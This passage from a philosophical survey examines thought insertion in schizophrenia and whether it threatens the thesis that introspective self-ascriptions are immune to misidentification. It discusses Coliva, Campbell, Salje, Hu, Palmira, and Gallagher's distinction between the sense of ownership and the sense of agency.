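On Coliva's view, a thought's origin does not determine whose thought it is, as with the telepath's thought about the garden. If Chris really had built a machine that caused "Kill God" to occur in the patient's mind, the patient would be right that the thought came from Chris, but it would still be the patient's own thought. The claim that the thought comes from Chris is about its cause, so it does not support the claim that Chris is the one who has it.

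A doctor could trace the nerves to find out whose legs a woman was feeling. There is no such independent test for thoughts because, as Coliva and Palmira argue, people have no grasp of what makes a thought theirs apart from being introspectively aware of it.

Coliva still has to explain why Frith's patient would say what he did. In her redescription, the patient still owns the thought but has lost the sense of being its author. The thought does not seem to him to belong with the rest of his mental life. If he is devout, for example, "Kill God" will not fit with anything he recognises himself as believing or wanting. Coliva draws on Lynn Stephens and George Graham, who argue that such a misfit can lead a person to suppose that another mind produced the thought. This explains why the patient attributes his thought to Chris without implying that it was ever anyone else's.

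Campbell and Coliva therefore agree that the patient knows the thought by introspection, that he lacks the usual sense of having produced it, and that Chris is not involved. But Campbell counts authorship as part of ownership, so for him a mistake about the author is a mistake about whose thought it is. Coliva counts such a mistake as one about where the thought came from. If the patient goes on to say that the thought is not his, she thinks he is saying something irrational rather than making an ordinary mistake.

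### Whether to cure or to correct

In her second paper, *On What There Really Is to Our Notion of Ownership* (2002), Coliva considers two readings of Campbell's proposal. The first is that there is a single kind of ownership with two conditions, so a person owns a thought only if she is introspectively aware of it and also formed it. The second is that there are two kinds of ownership, one for each condition. Coliva argues against the first reading and says her objections apply equally to the second.

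If the conditions are independent, a person could satisfy one without the other. Coliva illustrates this with multiple personality, assuming that it literally involves two people in one body. Suppose one of them has access to thoughts that the other produces. The one with access could then say "I'm thinking that it is raining, but this is not my thought", and she would be right.

On Campbell's model, the patient's report is false but reasonable, and in unusual enough circumstances it could be true. Coliva asks why, if so, we treat it as a symptom of mental illness and try to cure the patient, when a mistake about who produced something would at most call for correction. A songwriter might believe she made up a tune that she actually heard on the radio years ago. Her friends could correct her by playing the record, and they would not think she was ill. Coliva thinks the patient's report differs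 in kind from such a mistake, and that Campbell's model makes the two look too similar.

Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, accepts part of this. If it is an obvious a priori truth that the thoughts people introspect are their own, then the reports, taken at face value, contradict themselves. But that claim is what is in dispute, and declaring the reports unintelligible to protect it looks ad hoc. Some of these patients reason perfectly well, and the inserted thoughts may occur only occasionally, during otherwise normal functioning. Billon adds that the reports puzzle us only because we assume the patients mean what they say.

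He also rejects the inference from treatment to irrationality. Doctors treat patients mainly because the patients are suffering, and would do so even if there were nothing to correct. "Mental illness does not entail meaninglessness," he writes. Other delusions support his point. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning his water has a coherent belief that could be true, but if he holds to it whatever the laboratory finds, a psychiatrist will still regard it as a symptom. A belief can call for treatment because of how someone came to hold it, or because no evidence will shift it, even if its content is possible. So the contrast between curing and correcting gives Coliva little help against Campbell.

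Coliva's point about how odd the reports are is stronger. The story about poisoned water is frightening but easy to follow. Billon notes that Jaspers, by contrast, believed thought insertion was strictly impossible to understand. On Campbell's account, the patient has just made a reasonable mistake about who produced the thought. This makes the symptom so easy to understand that the account may leave out part of it.

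Pickard takes a position between the two. She points out that clinicians do not class these reports with the disorganised speech that also occurs in schizophrenia, and that patients seem to be saying something meaningful. But she says the idea that a thought belongs to someone else, who has put it into one's mind, "tends towards the incoherent" under scrutiny. Like Humpston and Broome, she therefore separates the strange experience from the belief about whose thought it is.

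The variety of owners that patients name supports this separation. Elyn Saks, who wrote a memoir of her own schizophrenia, was once walking past some houses when ideas came into her head that she "instinctively knew" were not hers. She thought they belonged to the houses. It is hard to see how an experience could present an idea as belonging to a house. Pickard suggests that the patient starts with a thought that does not seem to be his, reasons that it must be somebody's, and settles on an owner according to his history and current worries. Campbell's phrase "broadly rational" fits "this doesn't seem to be mine" much better than "this belongs to the houses".

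However, even a rational response to an experience may be contradictory if the experience itself seems contradictory to the person. People who stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it often say that the rocks seem to move without going anywhere. They are describing what they see as well as they can, and nobody concludes that the notion of movement must have two strands. Similarly, a patient might say that a thought is his and not his because that is the best description he can find. His words would not be meaningless, as Billon fears Coliva's view implies, but they would not show that ownership has two strands either. Campbell's argument is weakest at its third step, because it depends on the claim that the reports make sense only if there are two strands.

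### Whether Coliva's principle begs the question

Billon complains that Coliva assumes what she is defending, but her principle and the immunity thesis are not quite the same claim. The thesis concerns the mistakes people can make about their thoughts, while the principle concerns what makes a thought somebody's. If the principle is true, it explains why the thesis is true, and that explanation can be useful even when the two claims are close.

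But the principle comes close to repeating what Campbell denies. The word "thinking" appears in both steps of the argument, and neither of its possible meanings gives him a reason to change his mind. If thinking a thought means having it in mind, Campbell accepts that the patient is thinking "Kill God" but denies that this is enough to make the thought fully the patient's own. If it means producing the thought, he accepts that people own the thoughts they think but denies that everyone who is introspectively aware of a thought must have produced it.

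Coliva thinks the whole dispute depends on whether someone could be introspectively aware of a thought without producing it. She says that they could not, and that the two conditions "stand or fall together". She also complains that Campbell supports the opposite answer with only an analogy. Campbell concedes that the two conditions do not ordinarily seem to occur separately.

Coliva examines Campbell's analogy between thoughts and signatures by imagining a person, NN, who sees "NN" on a piece of paper and wonders what part she had in producing it. NN's question makes sense because one person can look at a signature that another person wrote. Campbell needs introspecting a thought and producing it to be separable in the same way. His comparison with signatures assumes that they are, so it can't also establish that. Campbell is therefore as open as Coliva to the charge of assuming his conclusion.

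Campbell's own example of dictation favours Coliva. On his account, I am the author of a thought because of the immediate part I play in forming it, however much other people have influenced its content. If Chris's machine acts on the patient's brain, and the patient's brain then forms the thought "Kill God", Chris is like the man dictating and the patient is like the one taking notes. By Campbell's standard, the patient is both the author and the recipient of this thought, even though Chris is entirely to blame for it, so the case still does not separate the two strands of ownership.

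They would separate only if Chris formed the thought himself while the patient was aware of it from the inside. Byrne's "less puzzling variants" of thought insertion include a similar case, in which I have introspective access to the fact that you are thinking of something. Coliva answers that the patient would then be thinking "Kill God" too. That is less clear than it would be for a pain. The patient would certainly have the words "Kill God" in mind, but perhaps only as what Chris was thinking, much as a reader can follow a character's thoughts without thinking them on her own account. Coliva could reply that this is no longer introspection, just an unusually direct way of finding out about Chris. That may be right, but her definition of introspection would then restrict it to one's own thoughts, and the principle would have no independent force.

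Even so, the stand-off is worse for Campbell, because he is the one offering a counterexample, and it will persuade only those who already accept two strands of ownership. The counterexample may also fall outside the immunity thesis, which covers only judgements that rest on introspection alone. If being the author of a thought is like being the writer of a signature, it depends on how the thought came about, and the patient may be inferring this from how the thought feels. A mistaken inference of that kind would not threaten the thesis. Ivan Hu has since tried to build a version of the counterexample that avoids some of these problems by using which-misidentification.

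### Whether a clinical case could refute the thesis

Marc Champagne thinks the search for a counterexample among patients was hopeless from the start. In *Can “I” prevent you from entering my mind?* (2011), he criticises Shaun Gallagher, who had argued that philosophers could learn a good deal from testing the immunity principle against schizophrenia. After a long study of the psychology, Gallagher concluded in 2000 that the principle probably survives. He observed that patients complain that someone has invaded their own minds, so they still recognise the stream of consciousness as theirs. He added that it is "impossible to misidentify".

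Champagne focuses on Gallagher's word "impossible". He argues that clinical evidence could never show that a mistake is impossible, so Gallagher must have had another reason for saying it, one he could have given without reading any case histories. Champagne concludes that the principle is a matter for a priori argument, and he sees no convincing reason to think that pathology could ever overturn it.

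His own argument for the principle is less successful, because it shows only that Frith's patient owns his report, which nobody had questioned, and leaves open who owns the thought he is reporting. He holds that anyone who reports an experience must, logically if not in words, attach "I think that" to it. The patient would in effect be saying "I think that Chris thinks 'Kill God'", and so would have to treat the episode as his own. But when a woman says "I think that my husband is thinking about lunch", the same words make only her opinion hers, and the thought about lunch is still her husband's.

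*Self-Consciousness and Immunity* (2011), by contrast, treats Shoemaker's supposed tautology, that people who are aware of a pain are aware of it as their own, as a hypothesis that observation could refute. It argues that a person might be aware of a mental state without being aware of it as her own, even if every mental state belongs to someone.

Its main evidence is a woman known as FB, who insisted after a stroke that her left hand was her niece's. Examiners blindfolded her and told her before each trial which hand they were about to touch. She felt nothing when they said they would touch her left hand and then did, but she felt the touch when they called the same hand her niece's. In 36 other trials they announced a touch and made none, and she always reported no touch, so she was not just agreeing with them.

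The trials show that FB took the hand for her niece's and could feel touches on it. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that she represented the sensation as someone else's. Her answers are compatible with her taking the sensation to be her own, so she may have been wrong only about whose hand it was. Coliva's principle allows for that error, since it applies to sensations and thoughts, not to parts of the body.

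If the immunity thesis is a claim about what our concepts allow, Champagne is right that clinical findings cannot settle it in the way they can settle how common a symptom is. But cases can still bear on it. Philosophers changed their minds about memory because of imagined brain grafts, which showed that people could make sense of remembering another person's past. Campbell used his patients for a similar purpose when he wrote that their reports reveal a structure in the ordinary notion of ownership that we might not otherwise have suspected. For that purpose, readers only had to understand from the words of Frith's patient how a thought might be in his mind and belong to Chris, even if he described his experience inaccurately or never existed.

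## Whether disowning a thought is the right kind of mistake

Coliva's reply to Campbell concerns what it takes to own a thought. Other philosophers accept Campbell's distinction between a thought's author and its recipient, and ask whether the patient's mistake is the kind that immunity rules out. Salje (2016), in *Immunity to error through misidentification, introspection and thought insertion*, reduces the reports to one judgement: "Someone is thinking thought p, but it isn't me."

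When a patient disowns a thought, his judgement is false because he is the one thinking it. He also seems to be wrong only about who is thinking it. If he has misidentified the thinker, he must have identified the thinker in some way, which suggests that introspection involves identification. Salje answers that the patient disclaims his own thought, whereas immunity only rules out claiming someone else's.

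### Claiming and disclaiming

Salje takes this distinction from Frédérique de Vignemont's 2012 paper on awareness of the body. In a false positive error, a person attributes to herself a property that belongs to someone else, as the woman in the waiting room did when she took her neighbour's crossed legs for her own. In a false negative error, a person fails to attribute to herself a property that she has, as FB did when she insisted after her stroke that her left hand was her niece's.

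On the standard definition, which Salje calls the modal formulation, immunity rules out a particular false positive. A person cannot know by introspection that someone is thinking "Kill God", conclude "I am thinking it", and be wrong because the thinker is somebody else. Frith's patient instead had a thought of his own and attributed it to Chris. Salje concludes that thought insertion is no counterexample, and she notes that Coliva and Peter Langland-Hassan have given similar replies.

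A critic might answer that the patient had to identify a thinker to get the thinker wrong, and that perhaps healthy people also identify one but never make a mistake. Salje sees no reason to assume that the two kinds of judgement work alike. If introspection directly supports "I am thinking this", a patient who concludes that Chris is thinking it needs an extra step to get from himself to Chris. We can't infer from the patient's extra step that healthy people's judgements also include one.

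Salje's reply does not work on another definition of immunity, which she calls the constitutive formulation. On this definition, a judgement is immune if knowing that someone has a property, on the grounds for that judgement, amounts to knowing that one has it oneself. She finds the idea in Shoemaker's claim that to be aware of a pain is to be aware of it as one's own, and in Evans's claim that there is "no gap" between the two pieces of knowledge. Frith's patient knows by introspection that someone is thinking "Kill God" but does not know that he himself is thinking it. So introspective judgements are not immune on this definition.

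Salje takes this as a reason to prefer the modal formulation. A false positive would show that introspection works by finding a thinker and recognising that thinker as oneself, so philosophers would have to rethink what introspection is. A false negative could have many causes, such as self-deception, trauma, a powerful drug or brain damage, each of which might stop a person from drawing a conclusion that introspection fully supports. It would reveal something about the person's condition at the time but little about how introspection works.

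Salje thinks introspection presents people to themselves as themselves only when nothing interferes, whereas many defenders of immunity infer from immunity that introspection always does this. She uses the patients to argue that immunity can hold without what Johannes Roessler calls transparency, the claim that anyone who is introspectively aware of a thought is aware of thinking it.

This seems right. Coliva's principle does not require people to realise that the thoughts they introspect are their own, so a patient who fails to realise it is not a counterexample to it. But Shoemaker's supposed tautology is about what people are aware of, so it is false as it stands if patients' reports are accurate.

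### Whether a denial can be a misidentification

Ivan Hu argued in 2017 that people can also misidentify something by ruling it out. In his example, as Palmira retells it, a man visiting Yellowstone for the first time comes to believe, wrongly but with good reason, that it is not in the Rocky Mountains. According to Palmira, the visitor has evidence that something is in the Rocky Mountains but is mistaken about which places are. Similarly, if the man in Pryor's garden had looked at a real skunk and ruled it out, he would have wrongly answered the question "Which one is the skunk?" Palmira therefore thinks that calling the patient's mistake a false negative does not defeat the counterexample.

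Which-misidentification requires undercutting evidence, but the friend's remark in the Yellowstone case is overriding evidence. Hu could fix this by having the friend say only that the visitor's guidebook is unreliable about where the mountains end. The visitor would then lose his reason for excluding Yellowstone but keep his reasons for thinking that some places are in the Rockies.

Even with that repair, the example does not show that the immunity thesis covers denials. Philosophers usually state the thesis for judgements in which people attribute a mental state to themselves, and "I am not thinking this" attributes no mental state to the speaker. Hu and Palmira can extend the thesis to denials, but if immunity matters because it shows that introspection does not work by identification, as Salje argues, then a successful counterexample to the extended thesis would not refute the important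 part. The extended thesis is still worth testing, since Shoemaker and Evans both seem committed to something close to it.

### Hu's patient and Palmira's conditions

In Hu's proposed counterexample, a patient judges that she is not the author of a thought in her mind, then learns that her condition has hallucinatory effects. Hu holds that this undercuts her support for "I am not the author of this thought" but not her support for "Someone is the author of this thought". He points out that she can still report what the thought was, and that anyone who attributes a thought to Eamonn Andrews takes it to be somebody's. He also stipulates that she gives no credence to the eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's suggestion that there might be thinking without a thinker.

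Palmira sets three conditions that such a case has to meet.

1. The patient's denial and her general belief that someone is the author must rest on the same grounds.
2. Those grounds must be introspective impressions of the same type as the ones behind ordinary judgements about one's own thoughts.
3. It must be possible for new evidence to undercut her support for the denial without undercutting her support for the general belief.

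The condition about shared grounds is needed because the thesis concerns only introspection. If the patient's belief that someone is thinking the thought draws on another source, the case does not show that introspection can support that belief without also supporting "I am thinking it".

Palmira requires impressions of the same type because the thesis is about the kind of introspection everyone has. He takes this to mean that the patient could not tell her impression of the inserted thought from her impression of any other thought. That is hard to reconcile with reports like the one in case 89, where only the feeling set the thought apart. Many real patients fail this condition if inserted thoughts feel different, so Hu's argument would not apply to them, but if all thoughts feel exactly alike, it is puzzling that a patient disowns only some of them. Palmira grants that Hu's imagined patient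 meets the condition, so this problem does not affect their dispute, but it limits what we can conclude from the dispute about actual cases.

Most of Palmira's discussion concerns undercutting. Learning that her condition causes hallucinations gives the patient reason to distrust her impressions in general, not just her impressions of who the author is, so by itself it might undercut both beliefs. It wouldn't help if a doctor told her outright that the thought was her own, as in a variant that Palmira adapts from Joel Smith, because that would be evidence that her denial is false. Her general belief survives because of Hu's stipulation about Lichtenberg. The patient assumes that thoughts have authors, so whatever her illness has done to her impressions, somebody must have thought this one.

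Palmira then asks what part this belief plays in her thinking, and he argues that Hu's argument fails either way. If the belief is among her grounds, her general belief rests on introspection plus a philosophical assumption, and the requirement of shared grounds is not met. If it is instead a background presupposition, like a man's assumption that his eyes are working when he judges that there is a jay in the tree, her grounds are purely introspective, and the case appears to meet all three conditions. Palmira's answer to this second possibility depends on a disputed question about how experience supports belief.

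### Liberal and conservative views of warrant

Philosophers use "warrant" for whatever makes a belief reasonable by connecting it to the truth. When a woman looks at her hand and believes that there is a hand in front of her, her belief presupposes that there is a physical world and that her eyes are reliable. Liberals about warrant, such as Pryor, think her experience warrants her belief as long as she has no reason to doubt these presuppositions, even if she has no prior warrant for them. Conservatives, who follow Crispin Wright, think she needs that prior warrant. Wright holds that people are entitled to trust such presuppositions without evidence, since nobody could gather evidence for a physical world without already assuming that there is one.

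The two sides disagree about a short argument in the style of the philosopher G. E. Moore.

1. Here is a hand.
2. If there is a hand here, there is a physical world.
3. So there is a physical world.

A liberal holds that the woman can get some warrant for the conclusion by looking at her hand. A conservative regards the argument as circular, because what she saw was evidence only if she was already entitled to accept the conclusion. An everyday case illustrates the conservative view. A passer-by sees a woman raise a numbered card and a man bang a hammer, and concludes that the woman has bought a vase. He cannot then reason that, since a vase has been sold, this must be a real auction and not a film set, because what he saw was evidence of a sale only on the assumption that the auction was real.

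Palmira gives a parallel argument about introspection: here is a thought; if there is a thought, it has an author; so this thought has an author. On a liberal view, introspection can warrant the conclusion. If so, Hu's patient has introspective support for "someone is the author" and keeps it when she loses her support for the denial, so the counterexample succeeds.

On a conservative view, she can learn nothing from introspection unless she already has warrant for the presupposition that thoughts have authors. Given that the thought exists, that presupposition entails that someone is its author. Palmira concludes that her warrant for this general belief comes from her entitlement and that introspection adds nothing to it. The denial and the general belief therefore have different sources of support, and the counterexample fails. He adds that the same result follows from Coliva's own position,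 on which people need only assume such presuppositions and need no warrant for them.

So Hu's case works only if liberalism is true, and Palmira thinks this disqualifies it, because a counterexample should be a neutral description that every theory has to accommodate. He cites Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases of people who have justified true beliefs without knowledge, which philosophers with many different views accepted as a problem. A case that already assumes liberalism begs the question against Wright, who accepts the immunity thesis and rejects liberalism.

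But a counterexample that depends on a theory still counts for anyone who accepts that theory. Gettier's cases also depend on theoretical assumptions. He stated at the outset that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person deduces from it. His cases were persuasive because most defenders of the old definition accepted both assumptions. Hu's case is less powerful only because fewer defenders of immunity are liberals. By Palmira's own reasoning, though, liberals cannot accept the immunity thesis in the form he defends. Those liberals include Pryor, who devised the notion of which-misidentification.

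One can also doubt that conservatives escape. Suppose a woman is entitled, without evidence, to trust that letters have writers. She finds a letter on her doormat and concludes that someone wrote it. Seeing the letter is surely part of her warrant, because she could not have learned from the general principle that this letter existed. Palmira anticipates the point and replies that, for a conservative, access to the thought merely puts the patient in a position to use her entitlement. But the patient's entitlement covers the principle that thoughts have authors, and her belief is about one particular thought. If introspection supplies the part about this thought, it contributes to her warrant on either view, and Hu's case may depend less on liberalism than Palmira supposes.

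### How "I" gets its reference

Palmira also offers an explanation of why introspective judgements are immune. He starts from the widely accepted rule that "I" refers to the thinker of this thought. The rule does not settle how "this" picks out the right thought, or whether "the thinker" means the author or the recipient.

To explain how a person picks out the right thought, Palmira draws on theories that say people are directly acquainted with some of their conscious states. There is something it is like to have a thought, and on his view this conscious character is part of the introspective impression of the thought. A person who attends to the impression therefore cannot be attending to another thought by mistake. He does not claim that introspection is infallible. People who see a speckled hen may be unable to tell whether their experience is of 47 speckles or 48, but he thinks the character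 of a passing thought is simpler.

Palmira appeals to the patients to decide whether "I" refers to the author or the recipient of a thought. The patients deny that they authored certain thoughts, and they use "I" competently when they do. If competent speakers had to treat "I" as referring to the author of a thought they introspect, the patients would be breaking that rule. Palmira concludes that "I" refers to the recipient.

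Immunity then follows from the way "I" refers. When introspection warrants "Someone is the recipient of this thought", it also warrants "I am the recipient of this thought", since "I" picks out whoever has the introspective impression. Palmira sees no comparable link between introspection and authorship. If introspection could also warrant "Someone is the author", it would have to do so in some unrelated and unexplained way, so he would rather say that it cannot. The patient who denies being the author did produce the thought, so he is mistaken about what he did, not about which person he is.

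The argument from competent use has a flaw. By the original rule, "I" refers to the thinker of the thought that contains it. The word occurs in the patient's judgement, "I am not the author of that thought", and not in the inserted thought, "Kill God". Nothing suggests that he disowns the judgement. He could use "I" for the author of whatever thought contains it and still deny, without breaking any rule, that he is the author of "Kill God". The reports therefore do not show that "I" refers to recipients.

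Palmira's explanation is also limited. It secures the immunity of "I am the recipient of this thought", but people who say "I am thinking about what to cook" usually mean that they are doing something, and on Palmira's account introspection alone does not warrant that part of the claim. Campbell could accept nearly all of this, since he never disputed that patients know whose mind the thought is in.

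### Errors about the state and errors about its owner

Humpston (2018), in *Privileged Access and the Agent in Thought Insertion*, reports that Young also thinks the patient is wrong about the predicate. For Young, a patient who judges "I am having a thought that is not mine" is right about "I" but has misread the state he is in, like the driver who mistook a painted front for a barn. Young calls this mistake mispredication, and he restricts immunity to present-tense judgements about oneself so that mispredication isn't confused with misidentification.

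Humpston accepts this for the initial experience of an alien thought but not for the delusion that may follow. When the patient says that Chris is thinking "Kill God", he names the wrong thinker, which she counts as a misidentification. She is right that this is a mistake about who is thinking. But a judgement is immune relative to a particular term, and no one held that judgements about Chris were immune relative to "Chris". The patient also does not find Chris by introspection. Humpston allows that thought insertion may be compatible with the immunity principle.

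In *Explaining Inserted Thoughts*, Matthew Parrott (2015) likewise separates the experience from the patient's interpretation of it. He observes that patients, like other people, explain their thoughts by citing causes. Someone who notices herself thinking about the beach may put it down to being tired. One patient said that a thought "was given to me electrically". Parrott suggests that such an explanation might be an attempt to describe some impairment in the patient's access to his own thoughts, which would leave the usual philosophical picture of introspection broadly intact.

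Parrott gave a different explanation in a later paper, *Subjective Misidentification and Thought Insertion* (2017). He proposes that an inserted thought has something extra, whereas most theories hold that it lacks something ordinary thoughts have. The patient is aware of the thought in the ordinary first-person way, but he also has a sense that this awareness is highly unusual. A delusional pattern of thinking then leads him to believe that something else is inserting thoughts into his mind. This account fits the woman in case 89 well. It also preserves immunity to misidentification, because the patient makes his error in interpreting the oddness. But Parrott has to rely on the delusional thinking to explain why the patient attributes the odd feeling to another person and not, say, to a fever.

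In *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, Langland-Hassan doubts that thought insertion involves a distinctive experience. He argues that nobody looks for a special experience behind delusions about the secret service, and that the belief that someone is inserting thoughts may likewise be one of many forms that a fear of being harmed can take. If so, the patient's denial that a thought is theirs does not rest on introspection alone, and the immunity thesis does not apply to it. The proposal fits patients who feel under attack, but it fits less well with the man in case 68, who was merely unsure whether a thought was his.

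### Whether the patients might be reasoning well

All these accounts treat the patient's denial as a mistake to explain. In *On the rationality of thought-insertion judgements*, Verdejo (2024) instead explores what he calls the rationality hypothesis, that the reports may express fully rational judgements about who owns a thought. Campbell claimed only that the reports make sense, but Verdejo thinks they reveal how everyone judges whether a thought is theirs. He suggests that people rely first on whether they experience themselves as having caused or controlled the thought, and only secondarily on whether they can introspect it. On this view, a patient who introspects a thought without this experience of causing or controlling it has good reason to disown it.

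A judgement can be rational and false, so Verdejo need not say that the thought belongs to anyone else. But his hypothesis undermines the immunity thesis more deeply than Hu's counterexample does. If introspective awareness is not the main support for "I am thinking this", it is unsurprising that a person can have that awareness and still reasonably withhold the judgement.

People constantly have thoughts that they do not experience themselves as causing, which is a difficulty for Verdejo's account. A woman who finds herself thinking of a school friend for no reason does not wonder whose thought it is. On his account she should at least hesitate, unless she has some faint experience of agency that patients lack. Verdejo also recommends the hypothesis on ethical grounds, because it respects patients' capacity to reason. But respecting patients may require listening to them carefully without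 requiring the conclusion that they have reasoned well.

Verdejo also reaches the opposite conclusion to Palmira's about "I". He holds that people who attribute thoughts to themselves see themselves fundamentally as the agents of those thoughts, not as their introspectors. We cannot use the reports about "Kill God" and the nice garden to choose between the two views, because in each case the patient is both the author and the recipient of the judgement that contains "I". A better test would be an inserted thought that itself contains the word, such as Campbell's "I am tired". If that thought really came from Chris, it would be about Chris if "I" refers to a thought's author, as Campbell saw, but about the patient under Palmira's rule. Nobody can supply a real case of that kind, but a clinician could ask patients who they think "I" refers to when an inserted thought contains it.

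## The sense of ownership, the sense of agency and what inserted thoughts lack

Campbell and Coliva disagree about who owns an inserted thought, but they agree that the patient lacks the usual sense of having produced it. Many philosophers explain thought insertion by the absence of this sense, which they usually introduce with an example about the body.

In *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), Gallagher uses involuntary movement to distinguish the sense of ownership from the sense of agency. The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing something, such as a movement. The sense of agency is the sense that I am the one causing or generating it. When a man reaches for a cup, he has both and cannot tell them apart. When someone bumps into him and his arm swings forward, or a doctor lifts his arm during an examination, he has only the sense of ownership. He feels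 the arm move and has no doubt that it is his, but he does not feel that he moved it.

People have these feelings while they are moving, before they reflect on the movement. Afterwards they can also make judgements about what happened. In *Agency and Ownership in the Case of Thought Insertion*, Gallagher (2016) distinguishes the feelings from the judgements. For the man on the platform, they are as follows:

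| | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling during the movement | Present: he feels himself moving | Absent: he does not feel that he is causing it |
| Judgement afterwards | "I was the one who moved" | "I didn't do it, somebody pushed me" |

Some philosophers doubt that a sense of agency exists. Gallagher replies that without one, people would discover what they had done only afterward, by inferring it from evidence such as the position of their limbs. This is a good reason to think that people are aware of acting while they act, but a weaker reason to think that this awareness is a separate feeling, which could go missing while everything else stayed the same. Gallagher's account of inserted thoughts depends on there being such a separate feeling.

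### From movements to thoughts

Some patients with schizophrenia seem to lose the sense of agency even when nobody is pushing them. In a delusion of control, a woman may brush her hair just as she intended and still insist that someone else is controlling her. Martin and Pacherie (2013), in *Out of nowhere*, point out that such patients do not deny that the moving body is theirs. Like the man on the platform, the woman denies only that she is the one moving her arm.

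Lynn Stephens and George Graham drew a similar distinction for thoughts in the 1990s. As Hoerl explains, they were arguing against Sigmund Freud, who had written that in some illnesses the boundary between the self and the external world becomes uncertain. Stephens and Graham took this to imply that a patient could be aware of a thought without realising that it was in his own mind, which they found unintelligible. They relied instead on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between thinking as an activity, as when someone thinks carefully about a question, and thoughts that occur to people who are doing nothing to produce them. On this view, Frith's patient knows that "Kill God" has occurred in his mind and denies only that he thought it. The boundary between his mind and the external world is still clear to him, but he feels that something has crossed it.

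Gallagher's account has the same structure. The patient has a sense of ownership for the thought "Kill God", because it occurs in his stream of consciousness, but he does not feel that he is generating it. On either account, he correctly recognises that the thought is in his own mind and is mistaken only about where it came from. The judgement "I am having this thought" remains immune to misidentification because he has not confused himself with anyone else. Martin and Pacherie call this the standard approach.

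Stephens and Graham, unlike Gallagher, treat patients' denial that they produced a thought as a judgement based on what they take themselves to be like. They imagine Mary, a young mother who cares about her child and thinks of herself as a competent parent. The thoughts "Bad mother" and "You're hurting your child" occur to her, and so does "Joan Crawford!", the name of a film star whose daughter accused her of cruelty. Because Mary does not recognise in herself any beliefs or wishes that such thoughts would express, she gets the strong impression that someone else is speaking in her or to her.

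For Gallagher, the thought feels alien before Mary compares it with anything. If she later judges that it is not hers, she is reporting that feeling. In *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia*, Gallagher (2004) argues against top-down explanations of the lost sense of agency, such as Stephens and Graham's. In 2000 he was hopeful that the comparator, a proposed brain process that checks the predicted result of an action, could explain thought insertion, but he gives up on that explanation in the 2004 paper.

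Patients' reports give each side some support. Hoerl mentions a man who reasoned much as Stephens and Graham describe. He decided that a thought about films must be a friend's, because the friend was devoted to films and he had no interest in them. But for the woman in case 89, only the feeling distinguished the thought from her own, so a clash with her self-image cannot have made her doubt that it was hers. Stephens and Graham may therefore have described how some patients decide whose thought it is, while Gallagher is nearer to explaining why they ask.

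### Thoughts that people own without producing them

The main objection to both accounts is that people lack a sense of agency for many of their thoughts but do not disown them. For example, a woman waiting for a bus finds herself thinking of a holiday she took ten years ago. She did not decide to think of it and may not know why she did, but it does not occur to her that the thought might be someone else's.

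Obsessional thoughts make it hard to believe a defender who says that the thoughts just described are too mild to count, and that an overwhelming loss of agency would be different. Suppose that Ruth, another young mother, has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that the thought of hurting her child comes back dozens of times a day. She tries to suppress it, which only makes it more frequent. Billon observes that at some point such a thought can seem literally irresistible and the person's passivity complete. Yet patients like Ruth still acknowledge that the thoughts are theirs. An account of thought insertion has to explain why Mary disowns her thought and Ruth does not, although neither feels that she produced it.

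Influenced thinking, in which patients still own the thoughts that an outside force seems to control, is an even bigger problem for the standard approach. A mother with this symptom might say that a neighbour was making her think about hurting her child. She would lack the sense of agency and have someone else to blame, but she still would not say that the thought was the neighbour's.

The comparison with the body also counts against the standard approach, even though it made that approach attractive. The woman who says that someone else is controlling her arm does not deny that it is her arm. The matching complaint about a thought is "this is my thought, but someone is making me think it", which describes influenced thinking, a neighbouring symptom, better than thought insertion. Mary's complaint is closer to that of FB, the stroke patient who said that her left hand was her niece's. Billon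 adds that the standard approach requires an odd reading of what patients say. Someone who meant "this thought is mine, but I didn't produce it" would hardly say "this thought isn't mine, it's his".

Stephens and Graham answer the problem about Ruth by suggesting that obsessional thoughts are less specific in content than inserted ones and fit the patient's view of herself, so she has no reason to look for another thinker. Billon replies with evidence about intrusive thoughts in people who are not ill. He reports that 90% of the population has had such thoughts, and that in a 1978 study by Rachman and de Silva their content resembled that of patients' obsessions. Most people dismiss them easily because they don't believe a passing thought reveals anything deep about their character. Patients recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder still have the same thoughts and regard them as their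 own, but they stop taking them as a sign of what they are really like.

This evidence suggests that Stephens and Graham have the order of explanation backwards. Billon quotes the psychologist Christine Purdon on a loving parent who has a thought of harming her child. The parent may conclude that even good parents have thoughts like this, or she may start to wonder whether she is a "homicidal maniac". Either way, she has already taken the thought to be hers, and that is why it worries her. Similarly, Ruth's self-image is in danger because she already owns the thought, so she can't own it because it fits her self-image. The argument requires only that many people own thoughts that clash with their self-image, so it would work even if the true figure were well below 90%. A clash might still contribute to Mary's denial, but it cannot produce it alone.

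Gallagher's answer draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that experience always includes some anticipation of what comes next. Someone listening to a song, for example, half expects the next note. Gallagher proposes that ordinary thoughts, even unbidden ones, come with this kind of anticipation, though it may be completely indeterminate, and that inserted thoughts lack it. Ruth's thought would then be unwelcome but minimally expected, while Mary's would not be expected at all.

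Billon objects that this begs the question. Ordinary thoughts can take people by surprise, and the only reason to insist that people must somehow have anticipated these thoughts is that they did not disown them. Martin and Pacherie discuss another of Gallagher's suggestions, that inserted thoughts differ from unbidden ones because patients attribute them to somebody else. They reply that patients do not always do so. The woman who had thoughts about death, for example, could not work out whose they were. When patients do name someone, that attribution is part of what an account of thought insertion has to explain.

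Paulo Sousa and Lauren Swiney offer a more promising defence, which Seeger (2013) adopts against the objection in *Commentary on Martin & Pacherie. Out of nowhere*. Sousa and Swiney distinguish two kinds of sense of agency. One is the sense of intentionally guiding a thought, as when someone adds up a bill, and the other is the sense of causally generating a thought, which people have even when they never meant to think it. On their view, unbidden thoughts lack only the sense of intentional guidance, whereas inserted thoughts also lack the sense of causal generation. Ruth feels that her own mind keeps producing the thought of hurting her child, but Mary does not feel that her mind produces her inserted thought. The distinction could also cover influenced thinking, as Martin and Pacherie allow, because a person might feel that someone else was directing her thoughts while her own mind produced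 them.

This fits what Frith's patient said, that it was just like his mind working, "but it isn't". But it is hard to say what the sense of causal generation is like. The woman at the bus stop would probably report no feeling of having generated the thought of her holiday. If the only evidence that she has this feeling is that she calls the thought hers, the sense of causal generation is hard to distinguish from the sense that a thought is one's own, and calling it a kind of agency explains little.

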